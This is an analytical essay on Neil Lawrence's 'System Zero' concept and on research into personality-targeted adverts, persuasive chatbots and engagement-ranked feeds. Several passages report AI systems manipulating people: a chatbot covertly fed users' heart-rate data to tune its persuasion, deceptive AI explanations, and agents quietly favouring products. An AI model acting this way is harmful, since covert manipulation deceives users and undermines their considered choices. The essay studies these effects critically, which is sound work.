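# Neil Lawrence's System Zero: machine learning that exploits fast human thinking

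## What Lawrence means by System Zero

System Zero is the computer scientist Neil D. Lawrence's name for interconnected, non-sentient software that uses records of people's behaviour to learn how to influence them through their fast, automatic thinking. His examples include software that picks adverts, suggests friends or ranks the articles in a feed. He first used the name on his blog in 2015, built a longer argument around it in *Living Together* (2017) and returned to it in *The Atomic Human* (2024), a book for general readers. He thinks these systems are a more immediate danger than the superhuman machine intelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about.

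Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He did engineering work on oil rigs before moving into machine learning, and spent three years as a director of machine learning in Amazon's supply-chain team.

### Beneath the elephant

Many psychologists hold dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Daniel Kahneman, who popularised these theories in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, calls the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2. People use System 1 to recognise a friend's face across a room and System 2 to fill in a tax return.

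The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt pictures System 1 and System 2 as an elephant and its rider. The rider plans the day and believes he is in charge, but the elephant is far stronger, and he can do little if it wanders off. Lawrence offers a reason for the rider's mistake. To plan, a person needs a model of how they will react, and Lawrence suggests that System 2 may partly be that model. It has to be simpler than the person, since it sits inside them. It also has to exaggerate its own control, because a self-model in which every action depended on the circumstances would be useless for planning. If Lawrence is right, people will feel in charge no matter who or what is steering System 1.

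Lawrence calls the software System Zero because it sits beneath both System 1, the elephant, and System 2, the rider. It works like System 1, turning an input into a response without considering the context, but it acts at a lower level by changing what the elephant encounters. It therefore has no need to argue with the rider. Because it carries a great many elephants at once, Lawrence compares it to the turtle that carries the world on its back in the old story. The software has no direction of its own. People's recorded impulses steer it, and its actions shape the surroundings that prompt their next impulses.

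### The argument in steps

Lawrence does not number his steps, but his writings of 2015 and 2017 support this reconstruction:

1. Fast, automatic thinking dominates what people do from moment to moment.
2. Given enough records of behaviour, software can find out what moves people to act, without understanding them.
3. The operators of this software reward it for short-term responses, such as a click or a purchase.
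4. People do not perceive the influence while it is at work.
5. So people's behaviour drifts away from their considered preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, and their freedom of action shrinks.

Lawrence's opening claim, that the dual-process theories agree on the dominance of System 1, is too strong. A passage from Kahneman's book, reprinted by Farnam Street, describes the two systems as more evenly matched. Kahneman writes that System 1 cannot be switched off, but that one of System 2's tasks is to overcome its impulses. A driver skidding on ice, for example, can follow the drilled instruction to steer into the skid and stay off the brake, against every inclination. Lawrence's argument still works if fast thinking drives only a large share of the small acts that software records, such as continuing to scroll, which few people deliberate over.

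According to Lawrence, software can learn what moves people without understanding them. It stores what they saw and what they did next, and fits a mathematical model that predicts the response from the input. The model does not represent a person's motives, as a friend would when guessing their next move, but research on inferring private traits from digital records suggests that it doesn't need to if it has enough data. Its predictions are also brittle, because it takes account only of the inputs it has and fails in unfamiliar circumstances.

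Operators use experiments to turn a record of people's habits into a means of changing them. They run large tests on millions of people, varying what people see and keeping whatever gets more of them to click. Prediction alone would not give operators this influence. A shop can correctly forecast that a new parent will buy nappies without causing the purchase.

System Zero depends mainly on the choice of reward. In Lawrence's account, it emerges when developers build systems around short-term reward, because exploiting people's biases is the most efficient way to obtain it. Developers choose that reward for business reasons, and neither psychology nor the mathematics of learning requires it. The same methods would yield a different system if they were trained on whether readers were glad a month later to have read an article. That system would be much slower to train, which is presumably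 part of the reason operators prefer clicks.

When Lawrence says people do not perceive the influence, he means more than that it is secret. People see only occasional outcomes, such as an advert or a refused loan, and they understand one another's actions by imagining the mind behind them. Software of this kind is too unlike a person to be included in what he calls the "mental play". The claim is ambiguous, though, because someone can know that an operator tunes their feed to hold their attention and still not notice this happening on a given evening. Lawrence's argument requires only that people fail to notice at the time. Even noticing may be a weak defence, since people buy the sweets beside a shop's till despite knowing why they are there.

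A system that serves what people respond to drifts from what they would want on reflection only if the two differ. If a reader clicks on recipes and does want to cook more, a system that serves the clicks also serves the reader. How often people's responses differ from what they would want on reflection is an empirical question that remains open here.

Lawrence also argues from privacy that System Zero reduces people's freedom. People have some freedom to act because others cannot see all their motives, and a system that infers those motives from data removes that protection. But prediction alone does not make someone less free. A husband who knows what his wife will order in a restaurant has taken nothing from her. Prediction threatens her freedom when somebody uses it to decide what she sees on the menu, so the privacy argument also depends on the claims about experiment and reward.

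### Who holds the levers

The 2015 post and the 2017 paper use the name System Zero for different dangers. In 2015 Lawrence was forecasting what people could build within five years, and he was worried about power. Software would pursue whatever objective it was given, regardless of wider effects. A large part of society would then be subject to the wishes of a few, and it made little difference to him whether a sentient machine or a human chose the objective. He expected the motive to be ordinary profit, not a plot.

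By 2017 Lawrence puts less emphasis on the few and stresses that nobody planned the harm. When people think fast, they choose friends and reading that confirm what they already believe. The software records these choices and supplies more of the same, and communities form in which people don't question fake news. He likens the result to feeding people syrup because they drink it. In his account, the system is fully aligned with what people want "but not what we aspire to".

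The older and newer complaints call for different remedies and different evidence. The older one is that a few people have too much control. That problem remains even when users enjoy the results, and the natural response is to constrain those few. The newer complaint is that software feeds people what they click on rather than what they would endorse, and kinder executives wouldn't fix this while the software is still rewarded for clicks. Evidence that someone is deliberately steering a population bears on the older complaint. The newer one depends on whether people's responses really do depart from what they would endorse, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

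The book keeps both versions. In his Engelsberg Ideas review, *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, Bryan Appleyard quotes Lawrence on a "digital oligarchy" that draws its power from the personal data it has gathered. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes him on how little the companies understand their own systems. Together, these quotations suggest a less comfortable position than either version alone, in which a few people control the systems but cannot say what effects their control has.

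### The embodiment factor

Lawrence bases System Zero on a more general theory of how human and machine intelligence differ. *The Atomic Human* introduces it through Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke. Bauby wrote a memoir by winking to pick out letters, at about two minutes a word. The engineer Claude Shannon estimated that an average English word carries 12 bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. Bauby therefore communicated at about 6 bits a minute. Ordinary speech carries around 2,000 bits a minute, and computers exchange some 60 billion, so Lawrence argues that all humans are locked in, as Bauby was, when compared with computers.

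His measure of this condition is the embodiment factor:

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{compute power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

A high value means that an entity computes far more than it can ever pass on. In 2017 Lawrence filled in the formula with rough orders of magnitude, counting computation in flops, or arithmetical operations per second:

| | Desktop computer | Human |
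|---|---|---|
| Compute power | 10 gigaflops (10¹⁰ operations/s) | 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations/s) |
| Communication | 1 gigabit/s (10⁹ bit/s) | 100 bit/s (10² bit/s) |
| Embodiment factor | 10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 | 10¹⁸ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ |

In a talk called *Mind and Machine Intelligence* he turned the ratio into waiting time. A computer would need a couple of minutes to communicate everything it computes in one second. A person would need 15 billion years. (That figure follows if the brain performs 16 billion billion calculations a second and reports one bit for each, at 2,000 bits a minute.)

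Lawrence's estimates vary considerably. In the slides for *What Kind of AI have we Created?* (2016), he put the brain's computing power at one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives a human factor of 10¹³, a thousand times smaller than the value he published a year later. Those slides equate speech at 150 words a minute with about 100 bits a second, but at 12 bits a word the rate is 30. The 2017 paper gives 60 in the text and rounds up to 100 in the table. The comparison still holds, since even 10¹³ is a trillion times the computer's factor of 10.

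Flops divided by bits per second give operations per bit, so the factor isn't a pure number and its absolute size means little. The human and computer factors can still be compared because they share that unit. A more serious difficulty is that the two flops figures measure different things. The computer's figure is the work it does, while the human figure is the work a computer would have to do to simulate a brain. Simulating something can take far more computation than the thing itself performs. For example, a program that tracked every transistor in a pocket calculator would do vastly more arithmetic than the calculator. The human factor may therefore be much too high, and nobody knows by how much because, as Lawrence says himself, nobody yet understands how the brain works.

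The ratio mainly explains the blind spot. People can say so little of what they think that they must guess at one another's thoughts from slight signs. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa, and knows that her mother has been gravely ill. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she understands that he knows, though neither has spoken. Computers can transmit their states to one another, so they don't need this sort of understanding, and people have no practice in reading computers. Meanwhile, the data that computers collect lets them quickly bypass the reticence that protects people from each other.

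Still, the argument does not depend on the embodiment factor, because its steps require only behavioural records, experiments, a short-term reward and influence that people don't notice. A supermarket that studied its customers with paper and pencil could do the same thing slowly. The embodiment factor adds scale, and a reason to expect that people will keep missing the influence even as they become familiar with such systems.

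Conversational software complicates that expectation. In his book, Lawrence calls large language models and similar systems human-analogue machines, because their internal representation resembles the one people reason with. Such a machine can take a part in the mental play. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, he asks how people can stop a machine that understands and adapts to them from manipulating them. The influence of these systems can no longer be fully explained by their being too alien to notice.

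### From two systems to a spectrum

*The Atomic Human* also treats the psychology more loosely. In a lecture of the same title, Lawrence connects the words "reflect" and "reflex" with a two-way arrow, which suggests two ways of responding that interact. The book's example is Amazon, where software must promise a delivery date in the time a product page takes to load. If the customer orders, there is more time to plan the delivery, but the plan has to meet the date already promised.

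Lawrence likens the promise to System 1 and the plan to System 2, but says the two-system model does not cover what he saw. The same prediction recurred over different timescales and with different amounts of information. His ideal intelligence would have "a spectrum of answers", each suited to the time and information available. He is describing an ideal intelligence rather than the human brain, so he is not retracting dual-process theory, but he is looking for a more graded model than an elephant and a rider.

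Psychologists also doubt the division into two systems. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) cite David Melnikoff and John Bargh in conceding that it is reductive, but defend it as easy to use in research. The concession matters because the label "System 1" groups together speed, automaticity, lack of awareness and lack of control, which don't always occur together. A chess master's instant move is fully intended, for example, and an automatic worry can last all night.

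Another problem, according to de Neys's talk abstract *The smart System 1*, is that researchers do not understand well how intuitive and deliberate thinking interact. Lawrence's opening claim is about that interaction. According to the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich and others have also abandoned the labels System 1 and System 2 as misleading, and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

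If there is no single fast system, System Zero has nothing to sit beneath and the "zero" becomes a figure of speech, but I think the argument still holds.

The argument does not need the elephant metaphor, because people's answers to the same question change with the time they have. For example, someone offered another video at midnight accepts in half a second, but the next morning may say they would rather have slept. The half-second answers are plentiful and available immediately, so software that learns from them will fit people's quick reactions rather than their later judgments.

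The Amazon case shows that a fast answer constrains the slower ones that follow, which was only implicit in the elephant analogy. This is true however the brain divides its work, because by the time the viewer reflects, they have spent part of the night watching and the system has already adjusted the feed to the click.

In the two-system picture, Lawrence could treat fast thinking as subconscious, so influence through it was hidden almost by definition. If thinking instead lies on a spectrum from fast to slow, the claim that people fail to perceive the influence needs its own evidence about what they notice and when, because a quick answer can still be a conscious one.

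### Other uses of the name

Other authors use "System 0" differently. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, use it for an artificial layer that processes information before it reaches a person's fast or slow thinking. Ganapini and colleagues trace that usage to work by Massimo Chiriatti in 2021, six years after Lawrence's post. They treat the layer as an extension of the user's mind, whereas Lawrence describes something that works on the user from below. Their newer idea of "cognitive colonization", in which outside interests enter a person's thinking and feel like the person's own, is closer to his worry. Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025), in *System 0/1/2/3*, use the term for the body's contribution to behaviour before any thinking takes place, as when a walking machine with no computer control walks down a slope by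 the swing of its legs.

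## Adverts and chatbots that use personal data to persuade

Lawrence's argument depends on software being able to learn from records of people's behaviour what moves them to act. In 2015 he supported this with a study of Facebook likes, which users click to endorse a band, a film or a hobby. The study is good evidence that software can judge what a person is like. Researchers have since used adverts and chatbots to test the separate question of whether that judgment helps anyone to influence the person.

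### What Facebook likes reveal

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared how well software and people judge personality. The 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their likes, so the researchers could work out which likes went with which traits. Liking Salvador Dalí or meditation, for instance, was associated with openness, a taste for new ideas and experiences. Friends and relatives described thousands of the same volunteers on a 10-item questionnaire. The researchers then compared the software's judgments, and those of the friends and relatives, with the volunteers' own answers.

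The software's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with those answers, and the friends' judgments 0.49, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that the software captured about 31% of the differences between people and the friends about 24%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the software needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

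Lawrence expected such software to understand people better than they consciously understand themselves. The comparison with friends and spouses cannot show this, because it measured accuracy against the volunteers' own descriptions of themselves. But Youyou and colleagues also predicted facts about people's lives, such as health, political attitudes and drug use. The software predicted some of these better than the volunteers' own personality scores did, which gives Lawrence's view some support on those outcomes.

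However, the researchers did not try to change anyone's behaviour. To demonstrate influence, a researcher has to use the prediction to choose a message, then compare its effect with the effect a different message would have had.

### Adverts matched to personality

Two of the same researchers later did this with real products. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by personality, so the researchers picked likes typical of extraverts ("Making People Laugh") or introverts ("Stargate") and wrote different adverts for each group.

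| Product | Adverts compared | Clicks (odds ratio) | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Purchases or installs (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Matched or mismatched to extraversion | 1.00 | 15 against 10 | 1.54 |
| Crossword app | Matched or mismatched to openness | 1.38 | 661 against 507 | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game | Written for introverts, or the company's usual text | 1.30 | 374 against 324 | 1.15 |

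At rates this low, an odds ratio of 1.54 means that women who saw a matched advert bought about 54% more often, which comes to roughly one extra sale for every 19,000 of them. Almost everyone ignored the advert, matched or not, but a retailer with an audience of millions would still be glad of the extra sales.

The results are also uneven. For the beauty retailer, matching raised purchases but left clicks unchanged, which is odd if matched adverts work by triggering a quick reflex, since a click takes less thought than a purchase. In the crossword campaign, the gain came from people low in openness. Among people high in openness, the matched advert did slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the puzzle game, the researchers replaced "Ready? FIRE!" with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" People may prefer the second text whether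 or not they are introverted, though a further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then tries to show each advert to the people in that audience who are most likely to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the wording. In their *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and her co-authors agreed that this can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain the pattern of their results.

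The design of the first two campaigns partly guards against the possibility that Facebook simply found keener customers for one advert. That advert would then have done better with both personality groups, and matching would have shown no advantage. Facebook could still have produced the advantage by finding keener customers specifically when advert and audience matched. This is plausible, because an advert that suits its audience gives the software more responses to learn from. Delivery was certainly uneven. Among people low in openness, the matched crossword advert reached 18,210 and the mismatched one only 8,926, whereas a random split would normally have produced similar numbers. The puzzle-game campaign lacks even this partial protection, because it compared two texts in a single audience.

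Comparing matched with mismatched adverts can also overstate the benefit of matching, because an advert written for somebody else may put people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a pair of studies in which language models wrote appeals for donations, accounts for this by comparing both kinds with a generic appeal. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

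Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of targeting, which didn't leave the comparison to Facebook's delivery software. In their field experiment, 1,810 Facebook users installed a browser extension, one version of which replaced targeted adverts with untargeted ones. Without targeting, clicks on adverts fell sharply, and so did people's long-run use of the site. Personal data clearly affects how often people respond to adverts, but the researchers attribute this to a better match between users and adverts. Someone who clicks on an advert for a tent they were already looking for has hardly been steered. Facebook's targeting mostly changes which product a person sees. Matz and her colleagues kept the product the same and changed the words, which is closer to what worries Lawrence, and the gains were modest.

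*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested whether people resist targeted adverts when they know about the targeting, using political adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK. In the pilot, 565 people saw five adverts matched to their personality and five that were not, and half of the participants got a pop-up warning before the matched ones. The warning made no statistically significant difference, and the main studies confirmed that matched adverts kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning. These results suggest that Lawrence's argument could hold even if people noticed the influence.

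### Chatbots with a file on the user

Somebody has to profile the audience for adverts of this kind and write a version for each group, and the adverts cannot reply to the people who see them. Large language models remove both limitations, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 debate people live, and it persuaded better than human debaters did when it had basic demographic details about its opponent. Measuring what the personal data adds requires comparing GPT-4 with and without those details, because this result combines their effect with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human.

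Research on political messages suggested that using personal data would make a message only slightly more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) notes that tailoring a single written message to someone's demographics may add little, but leaves open the possibility that tailoring matters more in a conversation. It also notes that developers had probably not trained the leading models to be persuasive, and that doing so might change the results.

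In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a chatbot's arguments to each user's demographics or starting opinion. They tried three methods: putting the details in the chatbot's instructions, training it further, and scoring its replies with a model of what suits that user. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), personalisation had a small effect, and changing the model's size, its later training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions had a larger one.

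This may not be very surprising, because somebody arguing about rent controls will usually say what bothers them about the policy, and any competent chatbot can respond to that. Knowing that the person is 43 and lives in Leeds adds little. A chatbot without personal data still adapts to what the user has just told it.

By running thousands of conversations and keeping the methods that change the most minds, a developer can learn what persuades people in general, as opposed to one particular person, without keeping personal data on anyone. The weak results for personalisation count against Lawrence's 2015 emphasis on how intimately software would come to know each person, but much less against his 2017 account, which relies on mass experiments.

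Giving a chatbot personal data about its users did not make them feel closer to it, even over repeated conversations, in a study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot daily. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither. People rated the first two chatbots as far more personal, but those groups were no readier than the third to accept impossible suggestions in a final test, which asked for new uses for a household object. Closeness grew in all three groups, so repeated contact increased it even without personalisation.

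After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. The researchers wonder whether a chatbot feels intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But the chatbot's memory was empty on the first day, so its different instructions may be the cause, as the researchers acknowledge in a note.

One small effect fits Lawrence's worry better. As the days passed, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they did not report being more open with it. If that holds up, memory gives the operator a growing record that users don't realise they are adding to. The mostly null results also come from chatbots that nobody had told to persuade, and an operator who set out to exploit the same information might persuade people more effectively.

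Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closest to building System Zero on purpose. In their experiment, 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets while the chatbot GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

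These are large differences, and the data came from bodily reactions that nobody chose to share. But the chatbot without measurements also lacked the instruction to infer a state and pick a tone. It asked questions in 92% of its replies, against 68% for the other, which may have been more convincing simply because it asserted more. Giving the chatbot somebody else's heartbeat data would show whether reading the person mattered. The experiment justifies running that test, but with 24 people and opinions measured straight afterwards, it is far from proof that chatbots can exploit people's reflexes.

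Halfway through, the researchers told people about the sensors. Ratings of persuasiveness dropped, but there was no detectable change in how people's opinions moved. Since the announcement always came at the same point, the drop could have had another cause, such as tiredness. One participant said afterwards that they knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user, will have far more data than likes or a pulse. Akbulut and colleagues mention that agents can draw on data from other apps. An agent with access to a person's email and shopping would see what they bought, what they returned and what they were worrying about that week. It could also see whether its suggestions worked. And it might not need to persuade anybody. Someone who tells an agent to order more coffee never sees the brands it passed over, so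 an operator could favour one brand without arguing for it. Experiments that measure changes of opinion cannot detect this influence.

### Argument and fast thinking

A chatbot that argues about tax makes claims that the listener can check, dispute or think over. Its argument appeals to slow, deliberate thinking, so much of the research on chatbot persuasion is not about System Zero as Lawrence defines it. If the argument is sound and the listener still accepts it a week later, they have learned something, and the chatbot has not bypassed their considered preferences.

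Still, people who weigh a chatbot's claims rarely assess its confident tone, the order of its points or the absence of a question, and they don't see the facts it left out. A developer who rewards a chatbot for changing minds also isn't necessarily rewarding it for being right. If a slick argument changes as many minds as a sound one, training will reinforce both. Such a chatbot addresses slow thinking, but it learns as Lawrence describes, by trial and short-term reward.

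So the use of words does not settle whether Lawrence's worry applies. A better test would be whether people keep their new opinion after having time to think and learning how the chatbot chose its arguments. Most of the adverts above would be hard to classify even with this test, because few people have a considered opinion about why they installed a crossword app.

### Withholding data and pooling it

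Lawrence's first remedy was to withhold personal data, because software cannot characterise someone it has no record of. He immediately saw a drawback, since a doctor can do little for a patient who reveals nothing. He wanted people to decide who holds their data and to be able to take it back when they lose trust in the holder.

The advertising research exposes a weakness in this, because someone can guard their own data carefully and still be easy to profile if other people did not guard theirs. Matz and colleagues knew which likes went with introversion because users of a personality-test app had supplied both their likes and their test scores. They then used that knowledge to target millions of people, each on the basis of a single like, and most of those people need never have taken the test.

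Withholding personal data helps even less against persuasion that does not depend on it. A chatbot trained on what changes most people's minds will use the same methods on a user it has no data about. Withholding data may also make adverts more of a nuisance, since people used Facebook less when the browser extension removed targeting.

Data trusts, which Sylvie Delacroix and Lawrence proposed in 2019, address part of this problem. They let people pool their rights over their data and hand them to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interests. A user who objects to an advertiser's methods can only leave, but a trustee acting for a million users can bargain. The trustee can also read the terms that none of the users has time to read. Pooling also suits the problem better because one person's data can reveal things about others, which makes its use a concern for the group.

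A trust can refuse to supply its members' data, but it can't take back what an advertiser has already learned from people outside the trust. Members also have to trust the trustee, who would hold a richer collection of data than most advertisers do. And a trust that controls only data can't decide what a company rewards its software for, which is the part of Lawrence's argument that the chatbot research does not undermine.

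### Machines that explain themselves

In 2017 Lawrence also proposed, as a remedy, that developers give the machine a kind of self-awareness so that it can justify its decisions in terms people understand. He wanted this "not so it rises against us, but so that it works with us". He thought people could then see the machine as another character with its own reasons, and treat it as warily as they treat each other.

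Large language models, which Lawrence now calls human-analogue machines, have since made half of this real by giving reasons in ordinary language whenever someone asks. He still favours the remedy. In a 2025 talk at the bank UBS, *Human-Machine Collaboration in the AI Era*, he recommended systems that explain their conclusions in human terms, and welcomed computers that adapt to people after decades in which people adapted to computers. But he also said that computers have no complex internal model of who we are, which is hard to reconcile with the fear in his book that human-analogue machines will understand people well enough to manipulate them.

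The chatbot experiments raise a problem that Lawrence had nearly identified himself. His 2017 paper borrows a description of the human mind as a monkey brain with a press secretary. The monkey acts on impulse, and the press secretary, which is conscious thought, then explains the action in the best possible light. A machine that explains its recommendations could easily act as a press secretary too. If it can give a clear reason, it can also give an attractive one, and the user cannot tell from the words alone whether that reason produced the recommendation.

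Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valdemar Danry and others, which found that deceptive AI systems that give explanations convince people more than honest ones. However, Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Landes and others varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice. People seldom took the advice when the reasons were bad. Explanations therefore help people reject poor reasoning, but offer less protection against a good argument for something false.

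A record that does not depend on the machine's own account would help there. Wei and colleagues recommend a log of which signals reached the chatbot, when they arrived and what instructions it had for using them. They also recommend a visible sign whenever such data is in use, and an off switch that removes both the signals and the instructions. An outside investigator could use the log to check whether the chatbot left the pulse it was reading out of the reasons it gave. The log would not fulfil Lawrence's hope of making the machine a character in people's mental play.

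## Feeds and chatbots trained on what people respond to

Lawrence's main example of System Zero's effects is like-minded communities where people don't question fake news. He thought software fosters these communities by catering to people's superficial liking for agreement, even though at a deeper level they want to overcome their prejudices.

Lawrence's argument holds only if the software favours material that people would not choose on reflection, and if that material affects what they think. Researchers have tested both claims on real feeds, with mixed results.

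### How a feed learns

A social media site has far more posts than anyone will read, so software decides their order. It gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, and predicts how likely the user is to respond to each. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's software was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023, including reposting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such software typically weights the predictions, adds them into a single score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then records what the user does and uses those records to improve its later predictions.

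Engineers also use mass experiments to choose the weights. If arguments attract replies and keep people on the site, a larger weight on replies will do better in tests, whether or not the engineer knows why.

Platforms run some surveys and offer buttons for rejecting a post. But few users answer the surveys or press the buttons, so clicks and viewing time remain the main signals.

### When more use means less benefit

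*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a feed. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that they want whatever they consume. The paper introduces this mistake with the example of a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

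The user in the model has an impulsive self and a far-sighted self, and only the far-sighted self's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each post is worth *v* to the far-sighted self on average, and takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each post there is a probability *q* that the far-sighted self still has something to gain from continuing. There is also a probability *p* that the post hooks the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* "moreishness". Once the far-sighted self has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulsive self remains hooked, and gets nothing in return for the time. For a user who opens the app, this gives:

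$$\text{expected posts viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra posts they saw because they failed to stop. The extra posts lengthen the session and reduce the benefit.

In an invented example, each post is worth 2 to the user and takes up time worth 1. The platform picks one of two posts that have done well and tries adding more like it. Post A, an instalment in a series about restoring an old boat, makes people want to keep reading. Post B, a clip of two strangers shouting in a car park, makes it hard to stop.

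| Feed (invented numbers) | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More posts like A | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| More posts like B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Either change makes sessions 50% longer, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. But adding posts like A nearly doubles the benefit, while adding posts like B removes three quarters of it. If the platform keeps adding posts like B until *p* reaches 0.9, the net benefit falls to −4. The far-sighted self decides whether to open the app, so the user quits at that point, and the platform's figures collapse after climbing steadily.

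The model supports Lawrence's 2017 view that nobody needs to plan the harm. But it also allows for posts that are both more valuable and harder to stop viewing, so engagement and benefit can rise together for some time. Users who judge the app correctly are never worse off on average for using it, because they would stop opening it if they were. The app can leave people worse off than if it didn't exist only if they misjudge it, so it matters more whether Lawrence is right that they fail to notice its influence.

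The design of an app can matter as much as its posts. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report from a European think tank, points out that infinite scrolling and autoplay remove the natural breaks where people might stop. In the model, these features raise *p*. The model can't show how many real posts resemble the car-park clip.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

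In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then went through both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

Readers judged the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to be 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the most recent tweets, and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary; by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Readers also wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so on politics, what held people's attention differed from what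 they said they wanted.

Across all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06, so Lawrence's complaint holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by sorting each person's 20 or so tweets according to their answers. The top ten tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed. They were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So people still preferred like-minded tweets when they could choose tweet by tweet. This is some evidence against Lawrence's view that the preference is superficial.

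He could reply that a survey answer given seconds after reading a tweet involves little reflection. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents. Results may also differ for race and religion. Milli and colleagues cite Facebook research by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group.

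### Whether feeds change minds

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that like-minded material made up most of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020, although only a small part of it was political news. During the 2020 presidential election, they cut such material by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but showed no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

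In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues made a bigger change during the same election, replacing the ranking on some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological order for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. They also saw more untrustworthy content, which counts directly against Lawrence's example because the ranking had been showing them less of it.

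These experiments show what happens when people lose a ranking they have used for years. If the ranking changed their views early on, removing it later might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) because X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed, so the ranking was new to those of them assigned to it.

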